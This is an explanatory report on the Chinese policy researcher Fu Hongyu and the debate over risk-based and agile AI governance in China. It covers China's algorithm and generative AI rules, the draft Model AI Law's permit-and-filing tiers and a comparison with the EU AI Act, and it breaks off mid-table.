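# Fu Hongyu's case for risk-based and agile AI governance

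## Fu Hongyu's work and the Chinese debate on AI regulation

Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇) is a Chinese policy researcher who directs the AI Governance Center at Alibaba Research Institute (AliResearch), the policy and economic research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Fu writes about how governments and companies should govern AI, covering the regulation of algorithms, the assessment of their harms, transparency, and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media). Fu's work is part of a debate among Chinese officials, law professors and companies over how much law AI needs, how soon, and whether China should pass one general AI law or keep writing separate rules for each new technology.

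### Posts and publications

According to *Fu Hongyu*, a short University of Hong Kong biography from September 2025, Fu runs two centres at AliResearch, one for AI governance and one for the data economy, and is head researcher of Alibaba's Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Fu is also an adjunct associate professor of public administration at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance. Fu has led major projects under the National Social Science Fund, a state fund for academic research. Fu can therefore publish in university journals with university co-authors while working mainly for a company with a stake in the papers' conclusions.

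The biography names three reports and six journal articles, all by English titles and without dates or co-authors. Two of the articles have traceable Chinese originals. One is 应对不确定性挑战:算法敏捷治理的理论界定, which the biography lists as *Coping with Uncertainty Challenges: A Theoretical Overview of Agile Algorithm Governance*. It sets out a theory of agile governance for algorithms. The journal 图书情报知识 (*Documentation, Information & Knowledge*) published it on 10 January 2023. Fu is the last of the three authors, after Jia Kai (贾开) and Zhao Jing (赵静).

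The other match is less certain. The biography lists an article called *There Basic Issues of AI Impact Assessment: Policies, Mechanism and Reform*, where "There" is presumably a slip for "Three". On 24 April 2026 AliResearch posted *算法影响评估的制度定位、机制模式与改革启示* (roughly, "The institutional position, mechanisms and reform lessons of algorithm impact assessment") under Fu's name alone (Fu, 2026). The three parts of the titles are similar enough that this is probably the same article. If so, Fu wrote it before September 2025, and 2026 is only the repost date. An algorithm impact assessment is a structured study of the harms an algorithm may cause, often done by the company that builds or uses it.

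For the other seven works the English title is all there is to go on, so these descriptions are readings of the titles:

- *AI Security as A Global Public Good* (report): AI security as a benefit that countries share.
- *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* (report): how AI can keep developing under rules that last.
- *Generative AI Development and Governance* (report): the growth of generative AI and its regulation.
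- *Building a People-oriented AI Governance System* (article): governance organised around human interests.
- *Realising AI Transparency: Methods and Content* (article): what to disclose about AI systems, and how.
- *Generative AI Governance Model and Risk Analysis* (article): the risks of generative AI and a model for governing them.
- *Clear and Transparent Data Technology* (article): openness in technologies that handle data.

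The last and most consequential item in the biography is that Fu is "a co-author of China's Artificial Intelligence Law (expert suggestion draft)". China has no such law, and more than one group of scholars has drafted one. Working out which draft Fu worked on requires looking at the state of Chinese legislation.

### Alibaba's interest

Alibaba develops AI models, sells access to them through its cloud business, and must obey the rules that Fu writes about. Song (2025) reported in *阿里巴巴重金押注云和AI* that in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, announced that the company would spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than in the previous ten years together. China Daily (2025) reported that Alibaba had released over 300 open-source models since 2023, with more than 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivative models built on them. By February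 2023, Chinese authorities had already stopped Ant Group, the payments company in which Alibaba holds a large stake, from building OpenAI's ChatGPT into its platforms.

AliResearch has a stake in this debate. Another of its directors, Gu Dengchen, heads its Policy and Regulation Research Center and has worked in Alibaba's public policy division, according to *Gu Dengchen* (CISS, Tsinghua University). Fu also speaks for the company's strategy. In September 2025, Fu welcomed foreign academics to Alibaba's headquarters and explained the company's open-source philosophy, according to *IGPP Organizes International Academic Delegation Visit to Alibaba Global Headquarters* (IGPP, Fudan University, 2025). Alibaba also helps write AI standards. A vice-president from its cloud unit sits on the 41-member AI standards committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, alongside people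 from Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, according to *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (TechNode, 2024).

The ethics committee is a more ambiguous case. Alizila's *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, the company's own account, describes a committee that has six guiding principles and is responsible for designing an ethical framework, with accountability mechanisms, for areas such as algorithms and privacy. Its members are seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy, along with Alibaba's researchers and its legal and compliance staff. The committee gives Fu a close view of how a large company reviews its own systems, which few academics have. But the company self-assessment Fu writes about is also something Alibaba already does and would presumably like regulators to accept.

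None of this refutes Fu's arguments. A company researcher can be right that a rule is badly designed, and may notice before anyone in a ministry does. Alibaba also does not always benefit from lighter rules, since a heavy compliance burden hurts a start-up more than a company with its own legal department. But where Fu's work favours lighter duties, or letting companies judge their own risks, the case needs evidence from outside Alibaba.

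### Three ideas about regulation

Risk-based regulation means matching the weight of legal duties to the likelihood and severity of harm. An algorithm that recommends products and an algorithm that helps a judge choose a sentence may use similar mathematics, but the second can do far more damage to the person affected, so the law places heavier duties on whoever builds or uses it. Legislators usually do this with risk tiers, which are classes of AI systems judged to be similarly risky and given the same legal duties. Assigning systems to tiers is hard because the risk often has to be judged before any harm has appeared. Risk-based regulation has support in China well beyond the companies. A Chinese legal essay translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for different regulatory paths "according to the type and severity of algorithmic harm".

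Agile governance (敏捷治理) means regulating a fast-changing technology through early, limited rules that regulators revise as they and the companies learn. Wang (2025), in *Toward Agile Governance*, lists its core features as a balance among many aims, flexible response, continual adjustment and cooperation among the parties. A description this broad is hard to oppose, and the disagreements start over who decides that a rule needs revising and whose information they rely on. If companies hold most of the information, they will have considerable influence over the revisions.

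Self-regulation covers the rules, reviews and controls that companies or industry bodies set and apply to themselves. Examples include Alibaba's ethics committee and a developer's impact assessment of its own product. Self-regulation can replace law or be part of it, as when a statute requires a company to assess its own system and show the regulator the result. These arrangements are very different, so praise for "self-regulation" is unclear unless the writer says which one is meant.

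A government can adopt one of these ideas without the others. A parliament could write risk tiers into a statute and leave them unchanged for ten years, which would be risk-based but not agile. A regulator could revise its rules every few months while leaving companies no room to regulate themselves.

### The rules in force

Ministries and agencies have written most of China's AI rules so far, one technology at a time. The first of the three main rules covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, news or goods a user sees. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued it on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The second covers deep synthesis, media that AI has generated or altered, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. It dates from 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023.

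OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the agencies issued the deep synthesis rules. A third set of rules, on generative AI, followed within months. *Forum*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, recounts how the government drafted these rules, revised them heavily and brought them into force on 15 August 2023. The dates are consistent with agile governance, in which regulators act early and correct a draft after hearing objections, but also with a government having to write a new rule because the last one was already too narrow.

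The generative AI rules constrain providers mainly before a service reaches the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment. Jia Kai, Fu's co-author and a part-time researcher at the same Tsinghua centre, examines that duty in the policy brief *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. Jia points out that the rules left the content of the assessment open until February 2024, when a national standards committee published a technical document on training data, model safety and protective measures. The document is not compulsory, but Jia treats it as the necessary first step because regulators can only improve an assessment regime once they have one. This is Jia's argument, not Fu's, though it is very much in the spirit of their joint paper.

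Companies must also register generative AI services with a regulator, a duty known as filing (备案). McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) explain in *Regulating AI in China* that filing is meant to let regulators see which services are on the market and step in where necessary. By March 2024 companies had registered 117 large models with the Cyberspace Administration, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). Filing is in principle a lighter duty than obtaining a permit, and much of the Chinese debate about a future AI law is over which systems should need a permit and which should only need to be filed.

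China has kept adding rules and standards for AI. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes new rules on labelling AI-generated content and draft rules on ethics, both from 2025. By September 2025 China had also issued 30 national technical standards for AI, with 84 more on the way, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to build, test or document a system, and is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. Any proposal for stricter law has to compete with an official target for AI adoption. The government's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025, which Mayer Brown also covers, aims for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027.

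### A law still missing, and the drafts for it

In mid-2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards a general Artificial Intelligence Law. As of late 2026, China still has no such law, and the ministries' separate rules regulate AI in its place.

The editors of a Beihang University journal introduced a 2024 symposium in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) by saying that most academics now favoured speeding up AI legislation, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules all remained in serious dispute. The first essay in the symposium proposes equal weight for security and development as the law's core aim. That principle does not settle what a legislator should do when a safety duty slows a product down. At the end of 2025, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun still used much the same pairing in the title of the chapter on AI legislation in its volume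 *人工智能3.0* (2025).

Two unofficial drafts dominate this discussion, and the one mentioned in Fu's biography could be either. The Model AI Law comes from a research group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. It would require permits for AI products and services on a published "negative list" and only a filing for the rest. The rival draft, set out in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, comes from a group that includes the law professors Zhang and Yang. Its drafters belonged to seven universities and research institutions, and Global Times covered its unveiling in Beijing.

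The biography's wording fits the title of the Model AI Law but not that of the rival draft. The Model AI Law has "expert suggestion draft" (专家建议稿) in its title, both in version 1.0, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) makes available in English, and in version 2.0 as the Beihang editors cite it. The rival is a "scholars' suggestion draft" (学者建议稿). The label alone is weak evidence, however, because biographies are not always careful about such wording and version 1.0 credits only a research group.

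The drafting lists of the later versions are more informative. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) came out on 16 April 2024. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company. MLex does not name the company. It may have been Alibaba, but many other Chinese companies employ people who could have contributed to the draft.

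The drafters released version 3.0 of the model law at a legal forum on 29 March 2025, according to Yang Xingfang's report for the newspaper *Legal Daily*, *让知产力绽放新质生产力|智能向善的新解法*. A multilingual edition, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, followed on 28 June and credits 30 people, including "FU, Hongyu". The credits don't give employers, so this could be someone else with the same name, but that seems unlikely. The biography, which appeared three months after the multilingual edition, lists Fu as a co-author of a draft with a matching label. Fu of Alibaba therefore almost certainly helped to write version 3.0. Whether Fu also worked on version 1.0 or 2.0 is unconfirmed.

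Fu was one of 30 drafters, which is weak evidence of what Fu thinks about any particular article. The order of the list doesn't show how much each person contributed, because the names after Zhou Hui's are nearly alphabetical. Fu presumably found the draft as a whole acceptable enough to sign, but little more can be inferred. The co-authorship does raise the question of Alibaba's interest again, because Zhou and colleagues describe version 3.0 as offering incentives for open-source AI, and Alibaba, Fu's employer, is one of the world's largest publishers of open-source models.

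## Agile governance as an answer to uncertainty

In their 2023 paper, Fu, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing defend agile governance by arguing that algorithms expose regulators, companies and the public to kinds of uncertainty that older approaches handle badly. Outsiders cannot tell which parts of the argument are Fu's.

### The argument of the 2023 paper

Jia, Zhao and Fu start from the claim that algorithms, as they spread, undergo a "rule-oriented shift" (规则化转向), which means roughly that they start to act as rules. Food delivery illustrates this, though the example may not be theirs. When a platform's software decides how many minutes a courier gets for each trip, it sets a working condition, much as a contract or a labour regulation would.

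The authors then argue that neither existing approach copes well with such algorithms. Under "inclusive self-regulation" (包容性自规制), the state tolerates a new technology and leaves companies largely to control themselves. Under "regulatory supervision" (规制性监管), officials set binding requirements and check that companies meet them. One risk of self-regulation is that a company whose algorithm sets rules for couriers or users also judges those rules. Supervision avoids that problem, but officials have to know what to require, and with a new algorithm they often don't.

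Agile governance is Jia, Zhao and Fu's "third way". An expert committee attached to China's science ministry had already listed it among eight principles for AI in June 2019, according to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Jia, Zhao and Fu complain that people accepted the idea without working out what it meant. They try to define it by naming three kinds of uncertainty that an algorithm creates for whoever has to govern it. The names of the three kinds are theirs, and the explanations that follow are interpretations.

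Collective ignorance (共同无知) means that nobody, including the company that built an algorithm, knows what it will do once it is in wide use. Regulators usually worry that a company knows something they don't, and they can solve that problem by demanding documents. Under collective ignorance, this doesn't work because the company doesn't have the information either.

Objectives are fuzzy (目标模糊) when people disagree about what an algorithm should achieve, or agree only on a word such as "fair" that has several incompatible meanings. Relationship dependence (关系依赖) means that an algorithm's effects depend on how several parties interact, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible.

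The paper proposes three mechanisms: collective learning (共同学习), in which regulators and companies investigate a technology together; peer review (同行评议), in which other experts examine an algorithm or a decision about it; and feedback iteration (反馈迭代), in which regulators revise a rule after seeing its effects. The authors derive these from three cases: the risks of deep synthesis, the fairness of algorithms that predict crime, and responsibility for recommendation algorithms. The parallel lists suggest that collective learning addresses ignorance about deepfakes, peer review addresses disputes about fairness, and feedback iteration addresses the difficulty of assigning responsibility for recommendations. This pairing is an inference, since the abstract does not match the items, and collective learning would plausibly help with recommendation algorithms too.

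Deep synthesis is a good example of collective ignorance. When cloned voices and swapped faces first appeared, nobody could be sure whether people would use them mostly for fraud, political fakery or harmless entertainment. Chinese agencies eventually wrote fairly modest rules. Sheehan reports that providers must label content that might mislead the public, register users under their real names and prompt them to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. But the paper appeared on the day those rules took effect, so it cannot show how they worked.

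Recommendation algorithms have a longer record. What a user sees depends on the people who upload content, the user's own clicks and the platform's ranking software, so it is hard to assign blame for a harmful feed. Sheehan traces the 2021 rules to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps. Officials later added limits on price discrimination, protections for couriers, and a right for users to switch recommendations off. They also created a registry where companies file details of how they train and deploy their algorithms, and later reused it for deep synthesis and generative AI. This record is decent evidence that Chinese regulators build on earlier work, but weaker evidence for feedback iteration as a designed mechanism, because the courier protections came after journalists and academics had exposed conditions in the delivery trade.

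Jia, Zhao and Fu derive their mechanisms from the three cases, so the same cases can't test whether the mechanisms work better than ordinary regulation. That would require a comparison with similar technologies that governments regulated differently.

### Why "fair" can be a fuzzy objective

The crime-prediction case concerns software that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Courts might use these estimates when deciding whom to release. Fairness has more than one reasonable measure, and the measures can conflict. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from the paper.

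Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B will reoffend. In each group, a test catches 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
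| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A judge might call the test fair because a flag means the same thing for defendants from either group. A defendant from Group A who would never have reoffended has good reason to disagree, since they were four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a comparable defendant from Group B.

The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders the test catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is then

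$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot t \cdot \frac{1-v}{v}$$

With *t* and *v* both at 0.8, this comes to 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 20% for Group A and 5% for Group B. If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, *f* can only be equal when the groups reoffend at the same rate, when the test catches nobody, or when it never raises a false alarm. If a court required a 5% false-flag rate for Group A as well, with *v* still at 0.8, the test could catch only 10 of that group's 50 reoffenders.

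More evidence should reduce collective ignorance, but a regulator with perfect data on both groups would still have to choose between the measures. Peer reviewers can point out the conflict, which is useful because a company might report only the measure on which its product looks good. But they have no special authority to decide whether wrongly detaining one person is worse than wrongly releasing another. In *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang and Li argue that governments that rule by algorithm hide trade-offs between values and take politics out of decisions that are political, and they want political control restored. They seem right about crime prediction, so peer review needs the backing of a legislature or a court.

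Feedback can also mislead. In *算法偏误的公共治理*, a study of how to govern algorithmic bias, Gu and Guo (2025) list feedback loops from users among the causes of bias, along with the logic of the algorithms and the limits of human reasoning. If police watch people flagged by a crime-prediction tool more closely, they will record more of those people's offences, and the tool will look more accurate than it is.

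### The revision of the generative AI rules

China's rules on generative AI are the closest thing to a real test of these ideas since the paper was published. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. It required providers to ensure that both their training data and their systems' output were "true and accurate". Sheehan called this "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots, with good reason, because a language model generates text by predicting likely words, and no developer could guarantee that every sentence would be true.

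The final version came out in July, and Sheehan added a note to the study calling it "significantly less restrictive". The draft had required results, whereas the final measures require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of output and the quality of training data. They also exclude developers who don't offer their systems to the public in China. According to Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, a comparison of AI regulation around the world by two Peking University legal scholars, providers must still keep content lawful, label AI-generated content, protect personal data and prevent discrimination.

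The revision of the accuracy clause suggests that regulators learned from a mistake. The clause was unworkable, as a researcher in Washington could see from the text, and officials fixed it within three months. But companies would have wanted the same change, so regulators may instead have given in to them, and the revision alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The change could also reflect the priorities of other agencies. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone but issued the final version jointly with other agencies, some of which may have cared more about economic growth than about controlling content.

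The clearest evidence of company influence comes from the previous set of rules. Sheehan found that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, introduced and popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and that the term was then used in the regulation. Tencent influenced the regulation's vocabulary, but the labelling and real-name duties were still included.

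Later events count somewhat against the idea that companies simply control the process. Chinese authorities kept adding requirements after the 2023 measures, and Ling and Ma report that several technology companies received warnings or penalties that year for breaking the rules on generated content. Still, the revision supports Jia, Zhao and Fu only modestly, because officials changed the draft in response to objections before it took effect, whereas feedback iteration means changing a rule after watching it operate. The Chinese case stands out for its speed, but slower legislatures also consult on drafts.

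### Xue Lan's account

Xue Lan, the scholar most closely associated with agile governance in China, treats speed as central. Xue is a dean at Tsinghua University and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. In 2024, Xue published an article on agile AI governance with Jia and Zhao, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

In *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast episode, Kuo asked Xue to define the idea. Xue said that officials normally make regulations by gathering all the evidence, trying to leave no gaps, and having experts and stakeholders review the text. By the time they finish, the AI they set out to regulate has changed. Xue therefore argued that regulators have to move fast, give up on being comprehensive, and stop treating companies as enemies.

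Xue's argument is simpler than the one Jia, Zhao and Fu make, and it covers less. If the pace of AI development were the only problem, a bigger and faster regulator would solve it. But measures of fairness would still conflict even if AI stopped developing. However, Xue better explains why a government should accept an imperfect rule now, since waiting for a complete one also has drawbacks.

Xue has also applied the idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In a March 2026 speech summarised in *人工智能治理：挑战与合作* (China Development Research Foundation, 2026), Xue cited an evaluation that found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool. Xue wanted regulators to shift their attention from what AI systems write to what they do, with boundaries that move as the technology changes. The proposals included restricting agents' permissions,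 monitoring them throughout and making their actions traceable. These are more concrete than anything in the general definition. Several are precautions that a developer would have to build in before anything went wrong, which is slightly at odds with the idea of regulators learning as they go.

### Objections

A company that spends two years building a product wants to know what the law will be when it finishes. China issued its three main sets of AI rules within about nineteen months, and revisions can make rules stricter as well as looser. Kuo raised this concern with Xue by asking whether the 2021 crackdown on Chinese technology companies was a failure of agile governance or just another form of it.

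The best answer comes from Ling and Ma, who find compliance in China relatively simple because the rules are usually well defined and apply uniformly, so a company can learn what is prohibited more easily than under the patchwork of American law. An old statute is not very predictable either when a court has to apply it to a technology its drafters never imagined. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", and a company can adapt to a small change more easily than to a complete rewrite.

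This answers the objection for written rules but not for enforcement. Ling and Ma also describe how the central government may tolerate loose enforcement for a time to encourage a technology, then tighten it. Their example is self-driving cars, where cities ran trials first and formal safety requirements came later. A company can't look up a decision to start enforcing a rule the way it can look up a revised rule. Some of the written duties are also vague. The deep synthesis rules require content to "adhere to the correct political direction", and what that means can change without any revision to the text. Published review dates and transition periods would help a good deal without slowing regulation much.

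Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the more serious worry about Fu's argument because Fu works for Alibaba. Learning alongside companies is an obvious way for capture to start. Alibaba has stated its own view in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and the Chinese approach"), a 2024 draft paper with Tsinghua University. Its Alibaba authors were Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, not Fu. The paper favours flexible, agile rules, warns against regulating too early, and maintains that only those who develop and apply generative AI on the front line can directly perceive its risks.

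That last claim fits badly with collective ignorance. If nobody understands the risks yet, companies have no special standing to explain them, and regulators should run their own investigations. If companies see the risks first, the problem is unequal information, and the usual remedy is to make them disclose what they know. Neither case implies joint learning on the companies' terms.

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that its regulators do not depend on goodwill. Ling and Ma call the relationship "companion-style regulation" and compare it to a marriage in which the partners support each other and keep a close watch, but they make clear that the state remains dominant. Chinese regulators can demand access to source code, and some rules let them inspect algorithms on site. Keeping companies at a distance also has a drawback, because no regulator could have written a workable accuracy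 rule for chatbots without talking to people who build them.

The reply deals better with government's power than with its expertise. Officials who obtain source code still need someone who can interpret it, and Ling and Ma say that this style of regulation requires more professional skill from government. Peer review was meant to provide independent judgement, but independent peers are scarce. The Tsinghua and Alibaba paper cites Stanford figures showing that industry produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and academia 15. If most qualified reviewers work for AI companies, peer review could mean companies reviewing one another. Public funding for outside testers would do more to prevent regulatory capture than caution about meetings with industry.

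The hardest objection concerns irreversible harm. Iterating on feedback works only if the first mistake is survivable and regulators hear about it, which they may not if companies disclose incidents late. At the March 2026 forum, the economist Christopher Pissarides warned that governing AI's risks too late could easily cause irreversible damage, but also called regulation that stifles innovation self-defeating. In an interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated, Xue named loss of control over AI as the most worrying risk and said that "advance preparation is essential" and that past experience would not be enough to deal with new problems. Feedback is a form of past experience, so on Xue's own account agile governance can't rely on it for this risk.

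Harm on a smaller scale can also be irreversible. Someone who spends a year in prison because of a false flag gets nothing back when the regulator improves the test. Xu's *Experimentalist Governance* proposes a similar system of learning by trial, with both protection of individual rights and exemptions from liability. The exemptions encourage companies to experiment, but the people harmed in the experiment bear the loss unless the rights come with compensation.

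The best reply is that agile rules can come early, and that testing can happen before release. Pissarides suggested borrowing the regulatory sandbox from financial technology. Companies would stress-test and pilot high-risk applications in a controlled setting and release them only after the regulator approved. Low-risk applications could skip the sandbox. Sandboxes are still being developed. Lü, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Agile*, compared them in nine countries and found that governments differed on basic matters such as the sandboxes' legal authority and limits. A sandbox also can't reveal a danger that appears only when millions of people use a system.

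Even with a good sandbox, someone has to decide which systems must go through it, and they have to decide before there is any feedback to learn from. The Model AI Law's negative list, which requires permits only for listed products and services, is one way to make that decision.

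## Drawing risk tiers, and the contrast with the EU AI Act

Fu has no traceable public statement on how to draw risk tiers or on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024. One is most likely to appear in the articles on generative AI risk and people-oriented governance that the University of Hong Kong biography lists only by title. Fu may well have discussed the Act at a conference or with a Chinese newspaper. Without a record of such a statement, it would be wrong to attribute to Fu a view for or against the Act.

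In a 2023 white paper on generative AI, Alibaba called for agile governance and a framework that classifies risks over a system's whole life cycle, according to the 2024 Tsinghua and Alibaba paper. Fu's biography lists a report with a similar title, *Generative AI Development and Governance*, but nothing confirms that the two documents are connected.

The 2024 paper, which Fu did not write, describes the EU Act as requiring strict advance review of high-risk systems, softened at the last moment when France, Germany and others insisted on treating large models separately. It says this retreat has clearly succeeded, because the EU produced 23 good open-source models in 2023 and China only 15. This is poor evidence, because EU negotiators reached their compromise in December 2023, and it can hardly explain models released earlier that year. The paper also gives the EU's total as 21 a few pages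 later.

### Use, computing power and role

The most familiar way to draw tiers is by use. A legislator lists the purposes for which a mistake would be serious, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and attaches duties to any system built for them. This applies the duties where mistakes could do serious harm and leaves the same model unregulated in a film recommender. It works badly for general-purpose systems. A recruiter who pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten is using it as a hiring tool, even though its developer never designed or tested it for that purpose.

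Tiers based on a model's capability address that problem by regulating the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators often substitute the amount of computation that went into training. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

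$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on.

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 30% of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴. Yet the Tsinghua and Alibaba paper reports that Qwen2 outperformed Llama 3 overall. Alibaba was assessing its own product, but if the result is even roughly right, the better model used about half the computation. The threshold's big practical advantage is that a developer can calculate the number before training starts. But it misses small systems with serious uses, such as a program that ranks job applicants, which might need less than a millionth of Qwen2's computation.

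A law can also divide duties by role. With hiring software, for example, only the developer can correct skewed training data, and only the employer knows whether anyone reads the applications the software rejects. Role doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is, so dividing duties this way can only supplement the other methods. Companies also hold several roles at once. Alibaba, for example, is a developer, a provider and a major user of large models.

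### The negative list in the Model AI Law

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group combined these methods in the Model AI Law. The discussion below relies on the articles of version 1.0, in DigiChina's English translation. Fu's role in that version is unconfirmed, so this report does not attribute its wording to Fu.

Article 23 creates the two main tiers by requiring permits for AI on the negative list and filing for the rest. A national AI regulator would write the list and update it periodically, considering how important the AI is to the economy and society and how much harm could result if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it, or illegally obtained and used it. China's 2021 Data Security Law uses a very similar test to classify data.

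This test is sensible for software that controls a power grid, but much less suitable for AI that does harm while working as its owner intends. A hiring tool, for example, can turn down qualified women without being hacked. A regulator could stretch "illegally used" to cover unlawful discrimination, but the wording fits sabotage and theft better.

The draft doesn't include the list, which Article 73 requires the regulator to publish at least six months before the law takes effect. Because the draft defines what happens in each tier but not which products belong there, the list is easy to revise, but the law's overall burden is impossible to calculate.

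For listed AI, a company needs the permit before it starts research and development and before it offers a product. The applicant must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have specialist staff, quality and security systems, ethics review, and adequate premises and funds. The regulator has 10 working days for a preliminary review, then 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and it can extend that deadline by 10 days. If the 45 days and the extension are counted in calendar days, the process takes about ten weeks at most, not counting time spent correcting the paperwork.

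Two of the permit rules would be particularly awkward for AI developers. Article 26 requires a security assessment report with the application, but a company that has not begun development has no system to assess. The drafters may have meant a report on the planned system, but they don't say so. Article 29 requires a new application whenever technical improvements or changes in uses or users alter the risks. Developers update their models constantly, so how often they had to reapply would depend largely on how large a change the regulator was willing to ignore.

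Providers of unlisted AI file within 10 working days after launching the product. They submit their contact details, the product's area of application, the types of algorithm it uses and their own security assessment. If the materials are complete, the authority then has 30 working days to put them on file. Article 45 gives it no power to reject a complete filing because the product looks dangerous, but other articles let it intervene when it finds significant risks.

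This tier has duties besides filing. All developers and providers must test security before release and manage risks, and Article 46 requires all providers to audit their systems at least every two years. Article 43 also requires developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many purposes) to set up an independent supervisory body, made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a yearly social responsibility report. This applies whether or not their models are on the list. The "two-tier" draft thus has a third class, based on the type of model rather than its use.

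The drafters kept the negative list in later versions. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), version 2.0 separated permits more clearly from registration so that excessive compliance burdens would not damage business expectations. Global Times reported that it also added detail on open-source AI and intellectual property. In Zhou and colleagues' summary, version 3.0 still has a licensing and registry system based on the list, and adds rights for end users, protection for whistleblowers and a check on whether legal rules still suit the technology. It also has a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. The summaries mention no change to the rule requiring permits before development, to which a company like Alibaba would have most reason to object.

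The rival scholars' draft also singles out a class for special treatment, which it calls "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Unlike version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, the Zhang and Yang draft specifies when users, as well as developers and providers, are liable for misusing AI.

### The EU's tiers and timetable

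The EU Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, into four levels of risk. The top level consists of practices that the Act bans even with safeguards or consent, such as certain kinds of social scoring. *Chapter II*, an unofficial online guide to the Act, lists ten bans, two more than the 2024 text, and gives fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

High-risk systems come next. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Before selling a system, they must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Below these are systems such as chatbots, whose providers mostly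 have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no duties for the remaining systems, which are the great majority.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can designate a model as systemically risky even if it falls below the computing threshold, which partly addresses the problem that Qwen2 illustrates.

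The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. High-risk duties were due to apply to listed uses in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In June 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed both, according to *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, a compliance guide for Chinese companies from East China University of Political Science and Law (2026). The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A company selling hiring software in Europe in late 2026 therefore almost certainly doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties yet.

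The guide also warns Chinese companies that the technical standards are running late. This is a serious problem because a duty to have "appropriate" accuracy doesn't mean much to an engineer until someone specifies how to measure it.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose a company builds software that reads CVs and scores applicants from 1 to 100, and employers interview only those who score above 70. The table shows the company's main duties under version 1.0 of the Chinese draft and under the EU Act once the postponed duties apply.

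| | Chinese draft, unlisted | Chinese draft, listed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | No approval | Permit, with a decision in 45 days, or 55 if extended | No approval |
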